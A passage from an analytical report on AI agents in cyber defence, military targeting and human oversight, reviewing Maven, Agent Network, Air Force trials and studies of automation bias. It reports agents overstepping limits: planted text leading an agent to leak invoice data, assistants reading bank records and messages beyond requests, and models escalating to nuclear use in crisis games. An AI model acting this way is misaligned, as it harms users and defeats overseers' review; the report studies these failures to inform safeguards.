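The PHP emergency of October 2026 tested the first two premises on a very large scale, because an estimated 70% of websites use the programming language. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, PHP's developers released urgent fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models. The flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

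Attackers first tried to exploit the PHP2Shell bug on 17 October, four days before the patches, and mass activity began soon after the patches, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. Yet German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Dozens of experts said much the same a day later in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). Most of the published attack methods worked only under ideal laboratory conditions.

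In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but still no mass exploitation. On 28 October, however, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and getting into a network with links to the US government.

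For the first four days, a patching agent would have had nothing to install. Only blocking traffic or disconnecting servers could have helped. Once the fixes existed, most organisations turned out to have at least several days to install them, though a few chosen targets may have had much less. Nobody could know on 21 October which group they were in, so patching quickly was reasonable. Automatic patching would have been a good choice for any service whose owner could roll the change back.

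The episode casts more doubt on the second premise. Constantin reports that Japan's banks went offline. If they did so as a precaution, their customers were certain to lose service, all to avoid an attack that, as far as Japanese officials then knew, had not succeeded anywhere. The banks may still have been right, given what they knew. But an agent with the power to disconnect a bank would face such alarms regularly, and most would probably prove less serious than this one.

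### When waiting costs more

The second premise can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is genuine, *D* the harm from waiting for a person to review a genuine alert, and *E* the harm from acting on a false one. Acting immediately is better when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*E*. In the earlier example, nine of the 109 flagged alerts were genuine, so *p* is about 0.08, and *D* must be more than eleven times *E* to justify acting immediately.

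An office laptop easily passes that test. If isolating it by mistake loses someone half an hour, the agent should act whenever waiting would put more than about five and a half hours of work at risk, and an intruder who reaches a second machine can cause far greater losses than that. For the server that schedules an air force's refuelling flights, *E* could exceed *D* even when the alert is probably genuine. The premise therefore holds for only some machines, and an organisation can usually work out which ones in advance.

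Even where both premises hold, "alone" is too strong. In its guidance of 6 July, the Australian Signals Directorate accepts automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". For example, a person might authorise an agent to isolate any office laptop that shows certain signs of intrusion, and days later the agent might do so without asking. The person would not have approved that particular step, but would have considered the type of action and its likely consequences beforehand. A fixed script could handle the simplest cases. An agent is more useful when the signs need interpreting, but it is also more likely to be wrong in those cases.

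Defenders can also slow the attack down, which gives people more time to approve a response. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Australian government told its agencies to fix neglected basics first and said they did not need the most advanced models. It gave this advice while accepting that AI has cut attack times from days to hours. The British test supports the advice, since dividing a network into segments often stopped the model.

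### Containment, deletion and counterattack

The speed argument for letting agents act without approval is strongest for containment, such as isolating a machine, blocking an address for an hour or suspending an account. These actions stop the harm from spreading, and staff can reverse them in minutes. They still need a limit, because an attacker who learned what triggers an isolation could fake the signs on thousands of machines and make the defender's agent shut down the network. Limiting the agent to, say, 20 isolations an hour without approval would prevent this, but it would also slow the response to a real attack on that scale.

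Successful containment weakens the case for doing anything further without approval. Once the agent has cut a machine off, an intruder can do much less with it, so waiting an hour for someone to decide whether to wipe it does little harm. In the inequality, *D* has dropped almost to zero, while *E* has risen, because a mistaken deletion may destroy the only copy of a file or the evidence of how the intruder got in. *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate published with partner agencies in May, draws a similar line. It allows AI to run several response plans in parallel at machine speed, but calls for human approval for destructive or irreversible changes, including restoring a system or rolling back its data. Those last two steps are meant to undo damage, but they can also erase every record that staff have added since the last backup.

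Shutting a system down is only partly reversible. It stops an intruder about as well as isolation does, and staff can switch the system on again, but it erases the working memory, which often holds traces of the attack. If the system runs a pump or a radar, the shutdown may also cause harm before staff can restart it. An agent that can isolate a machine will seldom have a good reason to shut it down without being asked.

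The case for autonomy is weakest for counterattacks. Attackers commonly work through computers they have already broken into, so the machine that appears to be attacking an army may belong to a hospital. If the defender's agent deletes data there, the defender cannot restore it and may have broken the law or provoked another state. Blocking the traffic is usually as fast and mainly affects the defender's own network. Blocking may not be enough against a flood of traffic from thousands of machines, but a hurried agent is likely to choose the wrong machines to disable.

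Army Cyber Command is nevertheless planning agents for this kind of work, in a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. It chose one company's bid on 8 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*). The Army's public slides show the software landing on a laptop and making copies of itself for other devices on the network, with a prototype due around 23 November. According to an official page, the software must operate "with minimal human oversight", including in systems with no outside connection. Leaked documents obtained by The Intercept describe offensive missions as its main focus and list deleting a threat from its target as a possible action.

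Software inside a disconnected network needs autonomy because an operator may have no way to send it a stop command, not because attackers move quickly. The Army decides whether and when to send an agent into such a network, so people have time to approve the target, the permitted actions and an expiry date beforehand. The argument for Griffin therefore does not apply to ECHOTRIBBLE, even though the same command is responsible for both.

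### Low-risk tasks on a military network

In their May guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Task Force Lexington was already training agents to work on the Pentagon's network. Searching for intruders is arguably low-risk if the agent only reads data, but it is sensitive because a list of the agent's findings would show an enemy where the network is weak. Griffin's agents would also block, isolate and patch.

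The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took a somewhat different line in a statement of its own on 24 July, prompted by the OpenAI test. It said agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI. It advised them to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to expand an agent's autonomy and privileges only as confidence and assurance measures mature. It also said that people should still approve high-impact or sensitive actions, and that organisations should be able to review agents' actions and reverse them where necessary.

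The May guidance limited agents to low-risk uses, while the July statement treats those uses as a starting point. The change is smaller than it looks, since the May guidance also recommended increasing autonomy in stages, and the July statement refers readers back to it. But the July wording is easier to follow in practice, because a strict ban on anything above low risk would stop an agent from isolating an important server during an attack, when a quick response may be most valuable.

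The Army's method of loosening limits as agents learn fits the July advice if the results justify each step, but an outside reader cannot tell whether they do. The command could publish the missing figures without revealing much to an enemy about how the agents work.

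## Military decision support

Commanders usually choose from options that other people have prepared. Analysts gather and interpret reports and images, then propose targets. Planners work out which aircraft or weapons could reach each target, and at what risk. Software has done parts of this work for years, with people transferring the results from one program to the next. Agents can also make those transfers, so a commander may receive a proposed strike based on intelligence that no analyst has yet looked at.

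### From a drone image to an option

The main American system is Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the system's users increased from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs how Maven works from public demonstrations and unpublished company documents. Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked under some trees. An image-recognition model detects the launcher and puts a yellow box round it on the user's screen, and an analyst checks the label. An officer selects the launcher as a target, and the software compares the aircraft and other weapons nearby by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer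 picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says this used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

In all of this, a person chooses each next step, so no agent is needed. Language models are changing that. Maven's users can now ask questions in plain language, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and build assistants with access to military data and tools. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and suggested what to do next.

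Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026, goes further because its agents work without being prompted. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, they "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The project builds on the Palantir software behind Maven and on agent-coordination tools from Lumbra, a smaller company. The US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. MeriTalk reporter Perez writes that the project will start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", which probably means forecasting where a target will be or what an enemy will do next.

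In the launcher example, an agent of this kind might connect an intercepted message about fuel with a week-old satellite picture, search drone footage of the area, find the launcher and match it with an aircraft before anyone at headquarters asked about launchers. The Pentagon has not published enough to show how many of these steps its agents take unaided.

The Pentagon says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". There is no reason to doubt this about strikes, but "select" is ambiguous, since it could mean only the final choice or also the filtering before it. If the agents search 10,000 reports and show a commander three launchers, the commander makes the final choice, but the agents have in effect already rejected everything else.

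Brazilian researchers have published a design that is more explicit about the human role, although nobody has built it. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) describe an orchestrator that divides a commander's request among specialised agents, each with access to only some tools and data. One agent might rank targets by criteria the command has set in advance. Each recommendation comes with its supporting evidence, and none can affect an operational or weapon system until a human approves it. The agents have more freedom in office work than in combat, where they may only raise alerts and make suggestions.

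Braga and colleagues also propose measuring how long people take to approve recommendations and how often they override them. Both measures are useful, but a low override rate could mean either that the recommendations were good or that nobody was checking them. To tell which, the organisers of an exercise would have to include some recommendations they knew were bad and count how many of these the reviewers approved.

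### The Air Force's trials

The best public evidence on options generated by software comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas. Several companies and a team of military programmers each write software for one part of the job of a battle manager, who directs aircraft and weapons during an operation. Battle managers then try the software in simulated combat.

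The latest trial took place in July 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) describes the task as recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. It reports that the rules of engagement changed during the simulated battle, which would be a good test of whether software adapts to a commander's new instructions. But the account contains no performance figures, so the numbers below come from earlier trials.

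| Trial | Task | With AI | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 (called MASH) | Identify objects, match weapons to them, generate courses of action | Five or six jobs in the same time, by one officer's estimate | 50 to 60 minutes for one job |
| September 2025 (DASH 3) | Generate courses of action | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool | About 19 minutes; 48% viable |
| July 2025 (DASH 2) | Match a weapon to a target | About 8 seconds; 10 options | About 16 minutes; 3 options |

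In the most striking result, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports 97% for the best machine in DASH 3, against 48% for typical human performance. Seven teams took part, and without the other results, readers cannot tell whether the typical tool was nearly as good as the best one or much worse. One participant, an Air Force lieutenant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and found them helpful as a starting point.

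The DASH 3 simulation also could not fully include weather, so the organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. Software had mishandled weather two months earlier. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who worked on DASH 2, gave the example of a tool that recommended an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future". If the organisers did not announce cloud in DASH 3, a tool could have made the same mistake without losing marks.

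Sources also give different figures for DASH 2. Claude's times imply that the software was 120 times faster than people. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said it was 16 times faster. By Claude's count, the software produced about three times as many options as the human team, while the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a figure of 30 times. These sources may be describing different tools or runs. The Department's article describes accuracy as "on par" with people, and says one programming fix would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

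Two of the tools in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read the options for one problem. In practice, the software's ranking would determine which options the officer considered.

In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), the officer's estimate from MASH was five or six jobs in 50 to 60 minutes, or about ten minutes per job. This may be the most informative number on human involvement. Ten minutes is a large improvement but much longer than "within seconds", presumably because people were reading and deciding. The Air Force was still analysing the data from MASH when it gave this account. MASH also passed each tool's output to the next, so mistakes could build up.

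In at least one DASH trial, battle managers worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with AI, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice could not explain a reduction from minutes to seconds, but it might explain part of a difference in quality.

The trials are good evidence that software can produce plausible options much faster than a staff can, but weak evidence about real commands, where an enemy may have planted false data and a "viable" plan can still be unwise or unlawful. They also don't show how well people check the software's output. Officers' own plans were viable only 48% of the time, so the same officers might miss bad machine plans, although recognising a bad plan is usually easier than writing a good one.

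### Language models in crisis games

The DASH scenarios begin after fighting has started, but other researchers have studied whether language models would make a crisis more likely to turn into a war. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which three recent models played the leaders of nuclear-armed states against each other in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model ever surrendered or fully gave way. One model was restrained when a game had no fixed end and much more aggressive when there was a deadline.

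*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared the choices of more than 200 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models simulating the same teams. The choices broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their responses changed with details of the scenario. In another 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five older models run eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict.

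These games are weak evidence of how often an agent on a real staff would recommend an attack. The models in Payne's and Rivera's games played heads of government, with no human adviser to object and no one who would die. A game about a nuclear crisis may also prompt a model to produce a story in which the crisis ends badly. The sensitivity to deadlines is more worrying for decision support. A staff that tells an agent it has ten minutes may get more aggressive options than one that sets no limit, and the commander would see only the options. The DASH organisers could easily test this by running the same scenario with different deadlines.

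### The argument from initiative and interpretation

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) makes the most developed case against using such agents. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. She argues that some agents are unfit for lethal decisions however well they perform, so her case does not depend on their being aggressive or inaccurate. It covers only language-model agents that combine intelligence or manage a battle where the result may be a lethal strike.

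She starts from a requirement that most governments and scholars accept in some form, that lethal decisions need "context-appropriate" human judgement. She then argues that these agents take over initiative (which includes deciding what to look for next and when to ask a person) and interpretation (deciding what the evidence means). They also break a commander's goal into smaller goals, reorder them as things change, and use their memory of earlier events to decide how much evidence is enough. For example, an agent that remembers that shade from trees once made a vehicle look the wrong colour might accept a weaker match the next time, or send another sensor to check, without consulting anyone. The features that make the agent useful therefore also move decisions away from people.

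She therefore argues that a person who chooses among the agent's options no longer supplies the judgement the requirement calls for. In her view, human judgement must at least be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. But how the agent selected and read the evidence will mostly explain why a crew hit one house and not another. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person. The explanation for the mistake is that a police officer passed on the evidence of guilt but left out a video that proved an alibi.

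The requirement for human judgement is widely accepted but leaves much unspecified. Davidovic cites a draft text from United Nations talks, but it concerns autonomous weapons and would not clearly cover a strike that an officer orders from a list of options. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap. She also acknowledges that people want human judgement for different reasons, including safety, responsibility and human dignity. An agent that misidentified fewer houses than a human staff would be a good answer to her if the reason is safety, but no level of accuracy would be enough if the reason is dignity.

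Davidovic's claim about initiative holds for only some agents. In one of her examples, a commander tells an agent that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The commander has decided what to look for and left the method to the agent. An agent that scans everything continuously and flags whatever it rates as important takes much more of the initiative. When Davidovic wrote in April 2026, she could point to plans and prototypes but no confirmed system of this kind. Agent Network, as the Pentagon described it two months later, fits her description better than her main example did.

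Ordinary software can enforce some rules about when to consult a person without relying on a language model to interpret them, for instance by refusing to redirect a drone until an officer has approved it. She therefore goes too far in suggesting that written rules do not help because a model has to interpret them, and she recommends such safeguards herself at the end of the paper. The safeguards only work for actions that software can recognise, like moving a drone. With an instruction such as "ask if the evidence is doubtful", the model still has to decide what counts as doubtful.

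The final step is the hardest to assess, because the explanation for a strike depends on what is being asked about it. The agent's work may explain why the crew hit this house instead of the one next door, while the commander's judgement may explain why there was a strike at all, why it happened at night, and why the command accepted a risk to the neighbours. A person who chooses among options can therefore contribute a good deal. This argument is weaker if the agent also estimated how many neighbours were at home, because the commander's judgement of the risk would then depend on the agent's estimate.

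The prosecutor example has a similar limit. It shows that a bad selection of evidence can defeat good judgement, but a prosecutor who receives a fair file and asks about alibis is still exercising judgement. The example therefore supports only the claim that choosing among options isn't enough when the person choosing cannot find out what is missing.

Davidovic considers the objection that developers and commanders exercise their judgement earlier, when they design, test and instruct the agent. She replies that the agent goes through too many sub-goals and changes of plan for their intentions to explain the result. This is persuasive for an order like "maintain air superiority", which an agent could carry out in many ways, but much less so for "report any launcher of this type inside this area", where the result follows closely from what the commander asked.

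She thinks a ban is unrealistic because armed forces are already adopting these agents. Adoption alone is a weak reason, since armies were using landmines when most states agreed to ban them in 1997. A better reason is that a ban on software would be much harder to verify. To keep the final signature from becoming what she calls "window dressing", she instead proposes that governments stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it cannot work, test agents together with the people who use them, and limit how far a person may be from the facts that determine a strike.

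### What a human staff does differently

Commanders have always relied on other people to decide what reaches them. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that a battle manager, like "any good staff officer", prepares options for a general, and that the Air Force wants computers to do that work. A critic might say that if filtering by agents removes human judgement, then so did filtering by majors and captains, and that the police officer in Davidovic's own example is also a filter. One answer is that the staff's judgement is human, so the kill chain as a whole still contains human judgement. But that would be a poor defence of the old system if the staff's judgement were bad, so the comparison has to depend on what a staff can do that an agent cannot.

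A commander can ask an analyst what they left out, and an analyst who spent the night reading intercepts can recall the ones that did not fit. An AI agent can answer the same question more quickly, but its explanation may not match what produced the result. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, makes the case for these systems. Quoted by CSIS, he says his people previously spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. If software assembles the data, they have far more time to think. This is a strong point, though analysts do some of their thinking while assembling data, such as when they notice that a village has no recent photographs.

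Commanders may also have far fewer people to ask. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as one of over 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a tenth of that reduction would leave a commander with many fewer people who knew the material.

Staff officers also share context with their commander. They heard the morning briefing, they know that the general is worried about a ceasefire, and they can guess which facts would change the decision. An agent has only what someone has written down. But shared context can also lead a whole staff to make the same mistake. In August 2021 an American team in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours, interpreted what it saw as preparations for a bombing, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. No language model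 was involved, but an agent without the team's expectations might have suggested a different interpretation.

Defenders of the software also argue that it can counter habit. In DefenseScoop's account of DASH 2, a sergeant said he automatically thought of one type of reconnaissance aircraft when he needed to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Software that lists options from every service can narrow a commander's choice, but it can also widen it, though only if the unfamiliar options are near the top of the list.

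Finally, an analyst is responsible for mistakes and may face an inquiry or have to live with the consequences, and so has a reason to speak up when the evidence is thin. The effect is real but easy to exaggerate, since the Pentagon disciplined nobody over the Kabul strike. An agent has no such incentive, so the commander learns how uncertain its analysis is only if its designers have made it report this.

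The Pentagon responds that people remain in charge. Stanley says Agent Network keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", and the Department of War promises rigorous testing and a lower risk of unintended harm. CSIS takes a similar view of Maven, saying it can speed up targeting without loss of rigour because human analysts still validate the labels that AI puts on images. That reasoning is fair for image recognition, where an analyst can see whether the box contains a launcher, but not for a conclusion an agent draws from 40 messages and a satellite pass, which nobody can check at a glance.

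A Pentagon intelligence security official from outside the programme was enthusiastic about letting people build their own AI agents but expected that governing all of them would be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

Davidovic's argument succeeds against one arrangement, in which agents decide what to look for and how to interpret what they find, and an officer sees only the resulting options. A command can avoid that arrangement and still use agents. Its staff can set the questions, and an analyst can confirm the few findings on which a strike depends, such as who is in the building. The screen can also show the best evidence against each option beside the evidence for it. These steps take time, and a command that advertises options "within seconds" will be under pressure to skip them.

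### Gaza and Iran

Israel's war in Gaza produced the first detailed allegations about how quickly people approve targeting software's recommendations. The Israeli armed forces used the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which concerns individuals. An analyst decides whether to pass on each target the Gospel proposes. Both systems predate the current generation of agents. According to public accounts, Lavender scored people on how closely they resembled known militants, a statistical method similar to the scoring some benefit agencies use.

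In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to these officers, a person often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said that commanders accepted up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. The Israeli armed forces denied this. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts examined each target independently.

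It is therefore undisputed that the systems exist, but the figure of 20 seconds per name rests on anonymous testimony that the armed forces contradict. If the officers were right, one person could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A 10% error rate would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and checking the target's sex would have caught hardly any of the men among them. The software's accuracy is only part of the issue. The New York Times reported in 2025 that an AI tool for analysing phone calls had helped Israel locate a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari. The strike killed him and more than 125 civilians. After the software had found the right man, people either accepted the risk to civilians or misjudged it.

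The American war with Iran, which began in February 2026, involved much larger numbers. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, by CSIS's count, and 13,000 in 38 days, according to Stanley, who credits Maven with helping. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools and says humans made the final decisions. Reporting has linked Anthropic's Claude to the strikes through Maven, although Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over the company's limits on military use just before the war began. AFP reported in June that a legal briefing showed a role for Grok, Elon Musk's model. None of these statements shows how many of the 13,000 targets AI found, how many came from lists people had drawn up before the war, or whether any agent worked without step-by-step direction.

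They also do not show how long anyone spent on review. Many people can review targets at once, so the average of one strike about every four minutes, which critics sometimes calculate, is not the time spent reviewing each target. Giving each of the 342 targets a day an hour of one officer's time would have required about 43 officers on eight-hour shifts, which a large command could easily provide. If a single 20-person cell had handled them all, with each person working 12 hours a day, it would have had about 42 minutes of staff time per target to do everything from checking the image to choosing the weapon. The real figure depends on staffing, which Central Command has not disclosed. The command could publish the median review time without helping an enemy much.

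The worst known incident of the war was a strike on a school in the town of Minab, which killed about 170 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American investigation had found the United States at fault. Members of Congress have asked whether AI contributed. It may have, but that remains an allegation, and people have mistakenly bombed the wrong building many times without AI.

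A less deadly case has a clearer link to language models. In September 2026 CNN, citing unnamed sources, reported that US Special Operations Command had used AI that spring to help produce an intelligence report, which wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces planned to intercept the ship, and aircraft were in the air when further checks showed that the intelligence was false. There was time for those checks because intercepting a ship takes hours to organise, whereas a strike on a mobile launcher might leave a few minutes.

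## Whether people can review what agents do

Because people had time to check the report about the Chinese ship, they discovered that it was false. Reviewers also need enough knowledge to recognise a mistake, evidence that does not come from the agent, and the authority to refuse without it counting against them. If a finance officer with 60 payments to clear before lunch can approve each one with a click but must spend five minutes writing a justification for each rejection, they will reject very few.

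Experiments have produced a fair amount of evidence on time, knowledge and what reviewers can see. They have produced much less on authority and penalties, because volunteers in an experiment have no boss and no targets.

### Automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they usually saw advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right about half the time.

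People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 19% for those least familiar with AI, 29% for those in the middle and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that knowing a little about AI makes people overconfident in it. However, changing an answer is not always a mistake, since the advice may be right. The average participant got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so accepting help was often sensible. The experiment is better evidence about who defers to AI than about how much harm results.

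A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, comes closer to measuring harm. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

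Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. It should cover only people whose first answer disagreed with the AI. But 236 cadets doing five easy rounds, with AI advice in four cases out of nine, would produce about 524 trials with advice in total, and the paper analyses 516. The 45% therefore probably includes many people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to reject. Rejecting correct advice is still a danger. The paper cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after dismissing the combat system's correct identification.

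### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), the best-known critique of oversight rules, predates the current agents. It reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made by machines alone, others require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" human involvement.

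Green argues first that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When deciding whom to detain before trial, American judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favoured release. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining the recommendations did not solve the problem, since in some studies it made people trust wrong ones more.

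The second argument is that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, relying on judges' discretion to deal with its possible errors and biases. In Green's view, an agency whose algorithm needs frequent overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should publish evidence that both the algorithm and the planned human oversight work, and obtain public approval.

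The first argument is too general because much of the evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A benefits officer, by contrast, can compare a date in an agent's summary with the date on a letter. Green also cites a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. If a department will use a system anyway, a reviewer who catches half its mistakes is much better than no reviewer.

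The second argument still holds despite these objections, because a department is often allowed to use the system only on the promise that a person will review its work. The argument applies if the department has never measured how well its own reviewers do, even if human review works elsewhere. Most public accounts of government agents don't include such a measurement.

### People supervising agents

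With agents, as in the rent allowance case, harm can come from a series of steps that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Some steps later, planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name.

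Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions on requests of this kind. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
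| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the short description, which is close to what many products show, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from showing them the evidence. Arranging the evidence by consequence probably helped further, but the sample was too small to be sure. The arrangement did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and the two groups with full evidence each approved seven of 30 such requests. Even with the best display, people approved about one in four unsafe requests, although they saw far more of them than a reviewer at work would.

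Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions. Some of the overreach they approved seems reasonable, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. But about a third let the assistant read their bank transactions, and about a third let it read their private messages. Participants reported a high degree of control however the assistant asked for permission, so a reviewer's sense of control is a poor measure of protection.

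Programmers can be overconfident too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people working with a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes flawed in ways that did not show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), summarising what appears to be the same experiment, says that participants were confident even though they missed the hidden defects. They ran general checks rather than tests that would have exposed the defects. An official makes a similar mistake by confirming every page reference in a summary without asking what it leaves out.

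In one experiment, reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people watched an agent use websites designed to trick visitors, for example into accepting advertising. Their oversight helped avoid these tricks in 14 of 16 tasks. This was because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, not because they spotted the tricks. They reported noticing fewer tricks than people who used the sites alone, because they looked mainly at what the agent was doing.

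This result is encouraging because it means a cautious reviewer can prevent harm without working out exactly what is wrong. But the participants lost nothing by stopping, and that may have influenced their decisions more than anything on the screen. In a benefits office, the same caution would leave claims unfinished, and reviewers would have to explain the delay to a manager.

### Approval fatigue

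Reviewers who face too many requests stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which may also be among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Like other collections of incidents, these reports show how review fails but don't measure how often it does.

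Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness more than trust. If a department gives agents more freedom as their record improves, an agent may gain that freedom because tired staff approved its work without checking it.

### The arithmetic of review

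Suppose a department's agents together take 1,200 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one, about as long as anonymous Israeli officers said they spent on each name from Lavender. Reviewing every action would take 6.7 hours of work per hour of operation, which would need seven people doing nothing else.

The department instead uses software to flag suspicious actions for a person to review. If 1% of actions are harmful, 12 harmful actions occur each hour. The software flags 80% of them, or 9.6, and the reviewers catch 70% of those, or about 6.7. The other 5.3 get through, 2.4 because the software didn't flag them and 2.9 because the reviewers missed them.

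The department could try to halve any of the rates behind this result.

| Change | Harmful actions missed per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 |
| The filter misses 10%, not 20% | 4.4 |
| Reviewers miss 15%, not 30% | 3.8 |
| Both of these | 2.8 |
| Agents attempt half as many harmful actions | 2.6 |

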